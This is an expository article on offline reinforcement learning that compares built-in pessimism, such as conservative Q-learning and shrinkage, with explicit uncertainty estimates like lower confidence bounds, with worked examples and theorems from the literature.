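# Built-in pessimism versus explicit uncertainty estimates as routes to cautious AI behavior

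## Why do trained systems need caution on unfamiliar inputs, and what are the two ways to supply it?

A machine learning system learns its behavior from examples. It usually does well on inputs that resemble them, but on unfamiliar inputs it can be badly wrong, and its output may give no sign of the error. Built-in pessimism and explicit uncertainty estimates are two ways to make the system cautious on unfamiliar inputs. With built-in pessimism, the training objective pushes the system toward low values or cautious outputs wherever examples were scarce. An explicit uncertainty estimate is a number that measures how unsure the system is about a given input. A separate rule then uses that number to decide what to do, such as subtract a penalty or decline to answer.

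### Unfamiliar inputs and missing knowledge

An off-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. The usual mathematical guarantees for machine learning cover only the average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs outputs a probability for each, and the two add up to one. Given a photograph of a horse, it must assign at least 50 percent to one of the two animals, and may well assign 99, because it has no output for "neither". Classifiers also make confident mistakes on more ordinary inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two test photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark collection, that a strong image network mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83 percent certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88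 percent.

Low confidence can come from missing knowledge or from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but they could look the word up in a dictionary (it means head), while they have no way to find out how the coin will land. Not knowing the word is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and would shrink with more. The coin's unpredictability is noise, or "aleatoric" uncertainty in the technical literature. Caution on unfamiliar inputs is a response to epistemic uncertainty. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 20 percent after three days in a new country has more reason to doubt that figure than one who says 50 percent based on decades of local records.

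More data does not always reduce uncertainty about an unfamiliar input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small construction. Every training example comes from one location, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the label at a second location, which the training data never includes. A million more examples from the first location leave the uncertainty at the second unchanged, while a single example from the second removes it. Reducing uncertainty about an off-distribution input may therefore require data from outside the training distribution, and if the system cannot collect that data, the uncertainty is permanent.

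### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high, even when estimates err upward as often as downward. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, every option has a true value of zero, and each estimate has an unbiased, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten, although the chosen option is still worth nothing.

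The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Write $v$ for a true value and $\hat v$ for its estimate, let $c$ be the chosen option (the one with the highest estimate) and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as $b$ and at most as high a true value, so

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b .$$

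The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and $b$ does not depend on them. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more. This overestimate is largest when the options have equal value. It shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, or when the errors tend to rise and fall together.

The problem is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes an auction in which ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them. One bidder has a perfect estimate of its value, and the other nine have noisy ones. The perfect estimate wins only if the other nine are all too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. A well-measured option competing with poorly measured ones is at the same disadvantage.

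The resulting errors can be large. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the real policy problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment policy could beat a random one. The standard method fits a model to past placements, searches for the assignments that the model rates highest, and also uses a fitted model to estimate their benefit. It estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the system is right, does not prevent such errors, because a bias that is small on past data can become large on the different mix of decisions that the search selects. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that Bastani and colleagues examined, all but two relied on this kind of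 evaluation.

### Learning from a fixed record

The curse is most harmful when a system makes many choices in a row and gets no feedback on the results. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect reward over time. At each step, the system is in some state (such as a patient's condition), takes an action (a treatment) and receives a reward (an improvement, or none). A policy is a way of choosing actions given the state. A Q-value is the estimated total future reward from taking a given action in a given state.

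Offline reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a fixed record of past behavior, with no new trials. The behavior policy is the way of acting that produced the record. In a hospital, it would be the doctors' habits. In the industrial setting of *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), it could be any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control, and the learning algorithm has no information about which mixture it was.

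A common training rule, Q-learning, moves the Q-value of each recorded action toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a factor below one that discounts later rewards. The trouble is in the maximum. It runs over every action possible in the next state, including treatments that no doctor ever tried on such a patient, and the Q-values of those are guesswork. So the maximum tends to pick out an overestimate, and the training rule copies it into the Q-value of the step before, which feeds the step before that.

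A system that can act while it learns tends to correct this kind of mistake. It tries the overrated action, gets less reward than predicted, and lowers the Q-value. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system learning from a fixed record can't make this correction, so its errors accumulate. They reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which performance first improved and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so it was not ordinary overfitting.

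Missing feedback causes problems even when a system isn't maximizing anything. Suppose a system learns by imitation from a record that marks the best action in every state, and it errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states like the recorded ones. Levine and colleagues report that the worst-case number of mistakes over a task of $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead into an unfamiliar state where more follow. If the system can instead collect correct answers for the states it actually reaches, the number grows as $H\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, while $H\varepsilon$ is a single mistake.

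### Declining to answer

Unlike a robot in mid-stride, many systems can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, for instance by saying "I don't know". Prediction that allows abstention is called selective prediction. For example, a program that reads medical scans might pass the hard ones to a radiologist.

Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the system answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of those wrong, coverage is 80 percent and selective risk is 5 percent. A stricter setting might produce 500 answers with 10 wrong, lowering coverage to 50 percent and selective risk to 2 percent. Neither number means much alone, since a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest has a selective risk of zero.

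### Two arms

A toy problem illustrates both remedies. A learner must choose between two options, called arms, and each pull of an arm pays either 0 or 1. Past data consist of 1,000 pulls of arm A, with a mean reward of 0.6, and two pulls of arm B, with a mean reward of 1.0. The learner must pick one arm permanently and cannot test either first.

A naive learner compares the means and picks B. Yet an arm that wins only 40 percent of the time has a 16 percent chance of winning twice in two pulls. If the record held twenty such arms with two pulls each, the chance that at least one had a perfect mean would be about 97 percent.

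More data on arm A would not fix this. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove the same for a similar pair of arms with true means of 1 and 0 and noisy rewards. If the data include only one pull of the bad arm, choosing the arm with the higher observed mean loses at least 0.075 in reward on average, no matter how often the good arm appears.

The explicit remedy is a lower confidence bound, an estimate minus a margin that grows with its uncertainty. Take $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the margin, where $n$ is the number of pulls. Arm A then scores 0.6 minus 0.03, or about 0.57, and arm B scores 1.0 minus 0.71, or about 0.29, so the rule chooses A. In practice the margin is wider. Chen and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\log(4K/\delta)/n}$ for $K$ arms, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*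 (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the formal bound behind the rule, in which the possible loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best arm.

A built-in remedy changes the fitting instead. For each arm, let the learner choose the value $v$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - v)^2 + 10\,v^2 ,$$

where the $r_i$ are the recorded rewards. The sum favors a $v$ close to those rewards, and the added term pulls $v$ toward zero, the worst possible reward. The solution is the total reward divided by $n + 10$, as if every arm had ten extra pulls that paid nothing. Arm A gets 600/1,010, or 0.59, because its real pulls swamp the imaginary ones. Arm B gets 2/12, or 0.17. The learner again picks A, and at no point does it compute how uncertain either value is.

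Shrinking estimates toward zero is pessimistic only if zero is a bad outcome. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, zero would be the best possible reward, and the same added term would make the rarely tried arm look better than it is. Shrinkage is also routinely used to reduce overfitting, without pessimism in mind, and Bastani and colleagues show that it can produce large false gains.

### The two routes and three tests

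A system with built-in pessimism produces a value or an answer $f(x)$ for an input $x$ and acts on it directly. Any caution in $f$ comes from the training objective. A system with an explicit uncertainty estimate produces a prediction $m(x)$ and an uncertainty $u(x)$, and a separate rule combines them. The rule might choose the action with the highest $m(x) - \beta u(x)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, or allow an answer only when $u(x)$ is below a threshold. The estimate $u(x)$ often comes from the disagreement among an ensemble of models trained on the same task. A designer can adjust $\beta$ or the threshold after training, whereas changing the 10 in the example above requires fitting the values again.

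*Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) makes much the same distinction within offline reinforcement learning, between methods that learn deliberately underestimated values and methods that penalize reward according to the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment. In language models, the counterparts are training the model to say "I don't know" and measuring its confidence from outside. A hybrid method trains the model to state its confidence with each answer and withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. This confidence estimate is explicit, but its reliability depends on the training that produced it.

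Either route can fail in three ways, each of which gives a test. One test is reliability, or whether the system is cautious where it is wrong. Explicit estimates are easier to test for this because anyone with labeled data can compare them with the system's errors, while built-in pessimism shows only in behavior. But an explicit estimate can still be wrong. Young proves that under some training conditions, the disagreement within an ensemble falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change.

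Over-caution means declining or avoiding options that would have turned out well. If arm B does give a reward every time, both remedies lose 0.4 per pull, and with a fixed record nothing will reveal the loss.

Exploitability is how much the caution weakens when an attacker or the system's own optimizer searches for gaps in it. Because of the optimizer's curse, a search for the highest $m(x) - \beta u(x)$ favors inputs where the prediction is too high, and also inputs where the uncertainty estimate is too small. A search for the highest $f(x)$ favors inputs whose values the training objective failed to push down.

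## Are the two routes different in principle?

For an agent that learns from a fixed record, the two routes are similar. Both start from the value that best fits the data and subtract a penalty, and in simple problems either penalty can be derived from the same principle. In the best-known form of built-in pessimism, the penalty depends on how far the agent's policy departs from the behavior policy, the one that produced the record. In the standard explicit method, it depends on how often the record contains the action. More data therefore shrinks the explicit penalty but leaves the built-in one unchanged, unless the designer also reduces its strength.

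### How conservative Q-learning lowers values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the ordinary training loss for Q-values. The resulting method goes by the name CQL. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability that the agent's current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\beta(a|s)$ be the share of recorded visits to $s$ on which the behavior policy took $a$. (So $\beta$ is now a policy, and no longer the strength of a penalty.) The loss is

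$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

averaged over the recorded states. The squared error is ordinary training. It draws each Q-value toward its target $y$, which is the Q-learning target with an average over the actions $\pi$ would take in place of the maximum. The term with $a\sim\pi$ lowers the Q-values of actions that the agent's policy favors, and the term with $a\sim\beta$ raises the Q-values of actions that are common in the record. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

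If the Q-values sit in a table, with one entry per state and action, a little calculus gives the solution. For a single state, and up to a constant, the loss is

$$\sum_a\Big[\alpha\big(\pi(a)-\beta(a)\big)Q(a)+\tfrac12\,\beta(a)\big(Q(a)-\bar y(a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar y(a)$ is the average target for action $a$. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ to zero gives $\alpha(\pi(a)-\beta(a))+\beta(a)(Q(a)-\bar y(a))=0$, and so

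$$Q(a)=\bar y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

Suppose the behavior policy took a common action 80 percent of the time and a rare action 20 percent, while the agent's policy takes the common action 30 percent of the time and the rare one 70 percent. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty on the rare action is $0.7/0.2-1=2.5$. The penalty on the common action is $0.3/0.8-1=-0.625$, so CQL raises its value above the estimate from the data.

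So CQL does not underestimate every action. It underestimates the policy as a whole. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the penalty is $0.3\times(-0.625)+0.7\times2.5$, or about 1.56. This average is $\alpha$ times the quantity

$$D=\sum_a\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\beta(a))^2}{\beta(a)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be below its true value. They also analyze a simpler loss without the term that raises recorded actions. Its penalties are $\alpha\pi/\beta$, here 0.375 and 3.5, so with a large enough $\alpha$ every single Q-value is an underestimate. The cost is a larger average penalty, 2.56 instead of 1.56.

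The penalties also accumulate, because a lowered Q-value enters the targets of earlier steps. If $D$ were 1.56 in every state and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the policy's value would fall by ten times that amount, about 15.6. The agent therefore maximizes the return that the record implies, minus $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $D$ over the states it expects to visit.

The practical version uses a neural network. Its loss weights each action in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$ instead of using the agent's policy, so training lowers the value estimates of whichever actions currently look best. Those are the actions most likely to rank highly because of the optimizer's curse. The method never counts visits or measures uncertainty, and it needs no model of the behavior policy because it can take recorded actions from the data.

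The formula fails for an action that never appears in the record, because $\beta(a)=0$ and nothing in the loss stops the Q-value from falling without limit. Kumar and colleagues assume in most of their theory that this case doesn't arise, and they note that a designer can clip the values to a fixed range.

### Lower confidence bounds

The lower confidence bound for two arms extends to tasks with many steps. If an action appears $n$ times in a state, each appearance gives one noisy observation of the reward plus the discounted value of what followed. Their average typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound subtracts a margin of $c/\sqrt n$, with $c$ large enough that the result is very likely an underestimate.

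Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, work out such a margin for rewards between 0 and 1. No value can then exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the margin is

$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\,n(s,a)}},\;1\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its mean. Including $N$ makes the limit hold for all pairs at once. The cap at 1 covers actions with little or no data, whose error still cannot exceed the whole range of values.

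Buckman and colleagues' experiments use a grid of 64 cells with four moves in each, which makes 256 cell-move pairs. With $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 24 percent of the largest possible value after 80 visits and 48 percent after 20. With four visits or fewer, the margin covers the whole range of possible values, so the data have no effect.

Counting works only when the same states recur. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends the explicit method to linear problems. In these, known features $\phi(s,a)$ describe each state and action, and values are weighted sums of those features. The penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Lambda$ sums $\phi\phi^\top$ over the record. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this reduces to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair appears in the record.

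In general, the penalty can also be sensible for actions nobody has tried. Suppose the benefit of a drug is proportional to its dose, and the record contains 100 patients who took one tablet. Then $\Lambda=100$, and the penalty is $0.1c$ for one tablet and $0.3c$ for three, although no patient took three. The penalty is only as good as the assumption of proportionality.

### What more data does to each penalty

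In the example with a common and a rare action, 100 visits to the state give 80 records of the common action and 20 of the rare one. With 10,000 times as many visits in the same proportions, the count penalties fall a hundredfold and the CQL penalties do not change.

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records, $\beta$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agent's policy, $\pi$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| CQL penalty ($\alpha=1$), 100 visits | −0.625 | 2.5 |
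| CQL penalty ($\alpha=1$), 1,000,000 visits | −0.625 | 2.5 |
| Count penalty, 100 visits | 0.11c | 0.22c |
| Count penalty, 1,000,000 visits | 0.0011c | 0.0022c |

This can lose the agent a lot of reward. Suppose that in a one-step decision the rare action's true reward is 1 higher than the common action's, and a million records leave no real doubt about it. An agent that maximizes a lower confidence bound picks the rare action every time. CQL with $\alpha=1$ maximizes $x-6.25\,(x-0.2)^2$, where $x$ is the probability of taking the rare action and the subtracted term is $D$ for these two actions. The maximum is at $x=0.28$, so the CQL agent takes the better action 28 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.72 in reward per decision, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

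With very little data, the contrast reverses. Suppose the record has only five visits, four with the common action and one with the rare one, and the agent copies the behavior policy exactly. The CQL penalties are both zero, while the count penalties are $0.5c$ for the common action and $c$ for the rare one. CQL penalizes only departures from the behavior policy, however few visits the record contains.

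CQL's penalty does not fade with data because both parts of its loss are averages, so the number of records cancels out. Built-in pessimism can fade under a different weighting. For example, the shrinkage rule for two arms, which added $10v^2$ to a sum of squared errors, lowers an estimate by the fraction $10/(n+10)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If CQL used a sum of squared errors in the same way, its penalty would be divided by the number of visits. But a penalty proportional to $1/n$ shrinks faster than the error it is meant to cover, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so with enough data it would no longer guarantee an underestimate.

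In Kumar and colleagues' theorems, the smallest $\alpha$ that guarantees an underestimate falls as the dataset grows. For a single state with $n$ visits, it is $k/(D\sqrt n)$, where $k$ depends on the range of rewards, the discount and the acceptable probability of failure. Setting $\alpha$ to that value makes the average penalty $\alpha D$ equal to $k/\sqrt n$. Subtracting this penalty from the estimated value gives a lower confidence bound on the policy's value.

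The two methods are related in another way too. Buckman and colleagues derive a second margin, for the average value of a policy at a state, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_a\pi(a)^2/n(a)}$. Since $n(a)=n\beta(a)$, this equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+D}{n}},$$

with the same $D$ that CQL penalizes. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee of improvement over the behavior policy contains this factor as well. With 100 visits, it is 0.10 for a policy that copies the behavior policy and 0.16 for the policy in the table. With a million visits it is 0.001 and 0.0016. So $D$ measures how much a departure from recorded behavior adds to the uncertainty, relative to an uncertainty that shrinks with $n$. CQL has the relative part and lacks the scale.

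A designer could supply the scale by lowering $\alpha$ on a schedule. Buckman and colleagues object that such a schedule is principled only if it is based on an uncertainty function, which the designer might as well use directly. Tuning $\alpha$ by trial and error would require running the candidate policies in the real environment, which offline learning doesn't allow.

### How much harm one overestimate can do

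Buckman and colleagues' main theorem concerns any choice based on estimates. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimate. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. For every option $x$,

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)=\big[f(x^*)-\hat f(x)\big]+\big[\hat f(x)-\hat f(\hat x)\big]+\big[\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat x$ has the highest estimate. Dropping it, and replacing the last bracket with the largest overestimate anywhere, gives a limit on the loss:

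$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\min_x\big[f(x^*)-\hat f(x)\big]+\max_x\big[\hat f(x)-f(x)\big].$$

The minimum is small if just one good option's estimate is not much too low, but the maximum is small only if no option's estimate is much too high. Suppose the best of 1,000 options is worth 1, and every estimate is exact except one, which puts a worthless option at 1.5. The minimum is −0.5 and the maximum is 1.5, so the limit is 1. That is also the actual loss, since the agent picks the worthless option. If the estimates for all 999 inferior options were far too low instead, the agent would lose nothing. A pessimistic method uses this asymmetry by accepting more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates.

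To apply the theorem to offline learning, let the options be policies. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy, $V^*$ for the best possible value, and $U(\pi)$ for a number that very probably exceeds the error in the policy's estimated value. It adds up the margins $u(s,a)$ along the path the policy would take, with discounting. An "uncertainty-aware" method subtracts $\kappa U(\pi)$ from the estimate, where $\kappa$ runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1. Buckman and colleagues prove that its loss is very probably at most

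$$\min_\pi\big[V^*-V(\pi)+(1+\kappa)\,U(\pi)\big]+(1-\kappa)\max_\pi U(\pi).$$

Suppose the record documents an optimal policy well, with $U=0.1$, while some other policy has $U=10$. The limit on the loss is 10.1 with no pessimism, 5.15 with $\kappa=0.5$ and 0.2 with full pessimism, $\kappa=1$. At full pessimism, the limit no longer depends on the poorly documented policies.

Pessimism affects what data a method needs. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the assumptions researchers make about data when proving that a method learns accurately. The strongest requires records of every action in every state that any policy could reach. Arguably the weakest that still allows accurate learning requires records only of the states and actions that one optimal policy would reach. A method without pessimism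 needs something close to the strongest assumption, because it could overestimate the value of anything missing from the records.

Buckman and colleagues expect these worst cases to be fairly typical of real problems. In most real tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data provide little information about most of them. The values of some of those policies will be greatly overestimated, and the agent will probably select a bad one.

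### Staying close to the recorded behavior

Buckman and colleagues compare the uncertainty-aware family with a "proximal" family, whose penalty grows with the distance between the agent's policy and the recorded one. They measure this distance by total variation, $T=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a)-\beta(a)|$, and subtract $\kappa T/(1-\gamma)^2$ at each step. This penalty is severe. In the two-action example, where $T$ is 0.5, it is $50\kappa$ if $\gamma$ is 0.9, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10. Once $\kappa$ reaches $1-\gamma$, here 0.1, the method simply imitates the record.

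The argument that proximal methods are a special case of uncertainty-aware ones begins by splitting $U(\pi)$ into the uncertainty about the recorded policy and the uncertainty added by the agent's departures from it. The first part is the same for every candidate policy, so it cannot affect which one is chosen, and the method can drop it. For the second part, if the designer has no idea how uncertain any action is and assigns each the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the result is the proximal penalty. A proximal method is therefore an uncertainty-aware method with a trivial uncertainty function, one that assigns every action maximum uncertainty regardless of the data. Replacing it with a better valid uncertainty function gives a tighter guarantee.

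Buckman and colleagues count CQL among the proximal methods, the built-in methods that hold the agent near the recorded policy with a penalty or a hard constraint. They state that the penalties in these methods are all upper bounds on total variation, but for CQL that holds only after taking a square root. In the two-action example, $D$ equals $6.25\,T^2$. When $T$ is 0.5, $D$ is 1.56, which is above $T$, but when $T$ is 0.05, $D$ is 0.016, which is below it. No fixed $\alpha$ makes the penalty an upper bound for every small departure, so their theorem about proximal methods does not apply to CQL as it stands.

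CQL still has the family's main limitation, since its penalty depends on the two policies and not on the amount of data. But the penalty is milder near the recorded policy, where small changes add almost nothing to it. The shrinkage rule for arms is outside the family because its penalty depends on counts.

The experiments in the same paper mostly fit the theory. On the grid, Buckman and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 trials and varied the size of the record from one sample to 200,000. The uncertainty-aware method did best and approached optimal performance as data accumulated. The proximal method did somewhat better than imitation but stopped short of the optimum, as expected from its persistent penalty. They also tested four small video games with neural networks, where they could implement the proximal method but not the uncertainty-aware one. In Freeway, the proximal method barely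 improved on imitation, although a method with no pessimism came close to optimal when the recorded behavior was moderately random.

### Pessimism about whole policies

The argument so far suggests that explicit estimates are better whenever valid ones exist, but penalties that apply to one state and action at a time ignore how the unknowns are related. Suppose every patient in a record received two drugs together, the drugs' benefits add up, and neither does harm. The total benefit is 10 points, but the record cannot show how much of it comes from each drug. Either drug alone might have no benefit, so the lower bound for each is zero. A policy that gives one of the two drugs by coin flip has an expected benefit of exactly 5 points however the 10 points divide, but a method that uses the separate lower bounds values it at zero.

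Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by applying pessimism once, to the value of the whole policy at the starting state $s_0$. For each policy $\pi$, they collect all the value functions $f$ that are consistent with the data, in the sense that the error $\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)$ between a function's values and its own training targets is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. They score the policy by the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score:

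$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{f:\;\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon}f(s_0,\pi).$$

In the drug example, every consistent function puts the coin-flip policy at about 5, so its score is about 5.

The guarantee makes no assumption about what the data cover, but it requires that the candidate functions can represent both the true values and the training targets computed from any candidate. The possible loss relative to any given policy has two parts. Where the record covers what that policy would do, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Elsewhere, the error depends on how much the consistent functions disagree, and if they agree, the missing data do no harm. In linear problems with $d$ features and few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs about $1/d$ as many records as the explicit penalty in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*.

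Their approach also shows how closely the two routes are related. Consider a single decision, with $n$ records in all and $n_a$ of them for action $a$. The theory sets the threshold at $\varepsilon=K/n$ for some constant $K$. The lowest consistent value for the action is then

$$\bar y(a)-\sqrt{K/n_a},$$

which is the count-based lower confidence bound. Xie and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm, which replaces the threshold with a training loss. It minimizes $f(s_0,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)$, pushing the policy's value down while fitting the data. For the single decision, the solution is

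$$\bar y(a)-\frac{1}{2\lambda\,\beta(a)},$$

which is the penalty from the simpler version of CQL, with $\alpha=1/(2\lambda)$. So for a single decision, the explicit penalty and the built-in one come from the same principle, which is to find the lowest value the data allow. One version imposes a hard limit on the misfit and the other charges a price for it. The remaining difference is how the designer sets the limit or the price. In Xie and colleagues' theory, $\lambda$ grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$ when the candidate functions can represent the true values exactly, so the pessimism fades as records accumulate.

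The approach has drawbacks. Scoring every policy separately takes far too much computation in realistic problems. The practical algorithm avoids that, but in general its guaranteed error shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many records, compared with four times at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The threshold also depends on how well the candidate functions can represent the true values, which a designer rarely knows. Xie and colleagues left experiments to later work. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from human preferences with a fixed dataset, uses the approach as a backbone algorithm and contrasts it with subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the Q-values.

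### What carries over to deep networks

The case for explicit uncertainty estimates depends on their being valid, meaning that they provably exceed the error with high probability. Valid estimates exist for tables and linear problems. Deep networks are harder because training on one record changes the network's output for many other inputs, so the number of visits to a state no longer determines how accurate its value is, and the inequalities behind $c/\sqrt n$ do not apply. Buckman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the only valid uncertainty function anyone could implement for a neural network was the trivial one. Ensembles give usable estimates in practice, but Buckman and colleagues did not consider their theoretical basis sound. This left proximal methods as the only family with theoretical support in deep learning, despite the flaws that the same paper had proved in them.

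The proofs for built-in pessimism do not cover ordinary deep networks either. Kumar and colleagues proved lower bounds for tables, linear functions and a restricted class of neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work. CQL's good benchmark results are therefore empirical evidence, separate from its theorems.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against applying the linear formula to a neural network, even though the network's last layer computes a weighted sum of features. The linear guarantees assume that rewards and transitions are linear in the chosen features, and with arbitrary network features the resulting bounds can give misleading confidence. He suggests fitting the values on part of the data and checking whether the errors on the rest grow with the length of the task. If they do, the features are inadequate.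 How offline methods behave when the assumed form is wrong remains poorly understood. When the data don't cover what a good policy would do, Steier advises waiting for more data before deployment.

Recent theory has made more progress on simple problems. Chen and colleagues report that in tabular problems, methods that first estimate a model of the environment and then plan in it can now make the best possible use of data. Many standard forms of Q-learning, which skip the model, use data less efficiently in some regimes. It is unknown whether any model-free method can match the best model-based ones in all regimes, and sharp results of this kind are still rare outside fairly basic settings.

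Some work on built-in pessimism has tried to keep it from being excessive. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative training with targets that follow the recorded trajectory for several steps before relying on an estimated Q-value. The recorded rewards come from the actions of the behavior policy, which collected the data, so the learned values move closer to that policy's values. Kim and Oh prove that their method performs at least as well as the behavior policy. They also give a guarantee of near-optimal performance, which they say earlier conservative methods could not achieve.

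## Which route works better when an agent learns values directly from fixed data?

Explicit uncertainty estimates have done better on simulated robots with plenty of varied data, while built-in pessimism has done better with images and small datasets. In a 2025 comparison that gave every method the same tuning budget, two methods with built-in pessimism performed best overall. In all of these experiments, the agent learns values directly from the fixed data, without first learning a model of how its environment responds.

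### A comparison with a shared uncertainty estimate

Most comparisons between the two routes change several things at once, such as the network, the tuning and the uncertainty estimate. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) held these constant in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They built every method on the same value-learning algorithm, gave each access to the same uncertainty estimate, and tested each at four levels of caution.

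Offline algorithms typically alternate between estimating the Q-values of the current policy (evaluation) and shifting the policy toward actions with high Q-values (improvement). Designers can add caution at either step, with or without an uncertainty estimate, which gives four kinds of method.

| | No uncertainty estimate | Explicit uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caution in the evaluation step | CQL | Uncertainty penalty |
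| Caution in the improvement step | BCQ | Deep-SPIBB |

BCQ rules out any action that is too rare in the record compared with the most common action in that state. If the cutoff is 0.3 and doctors chose their favorite treatment 60 percent of the time, BCQ excludes every treatment they chose less than 18 percent of the time. The uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of $u(s,a)$ from the training target, which also lowers the values of earlier steps.

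Deep-SPIBB is Brandfonbrener and colleagues' own method. It leaves the training targets alone and limits how far the agent's policy $\pi$ can move from the behavior policy $\beta$:

$$\sum_a u(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the agent's total departure from recorded behavior, and changes to uncertain actions count more toward that limit. Suppose again that the behavior policy took a common action 80 percent of the time and a rare one 20 percent, and let $u=1/\sqrt n$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. After five visits to the state, the agent can raise the probability of the rare action to 27 percent. After 100 visits it can raise it to 50 percent, and after a million it can switch to the rare action entirely. CQL with a fixed $\alpha$ would stay equally strict throughout.

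Counting visits doesn't work with images, because the same image rarely recurs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used an ensemble of networks, each paired with a fixed network that has random weights. They trained each member to match its fixed network on the recorded states, apart from some added noise. The match tends to be poor on unfamiliar states, so the size of the mismatch serves as an uncertainty $u(s)$ for the state. Dividing $u(s)$ by $\sqrt{\beta(a|s)}$ gives an uncertainty for each action. If $u(s)$ were $c/\sqrt{n(s)}$, the result would be the count-based margin $c/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$.

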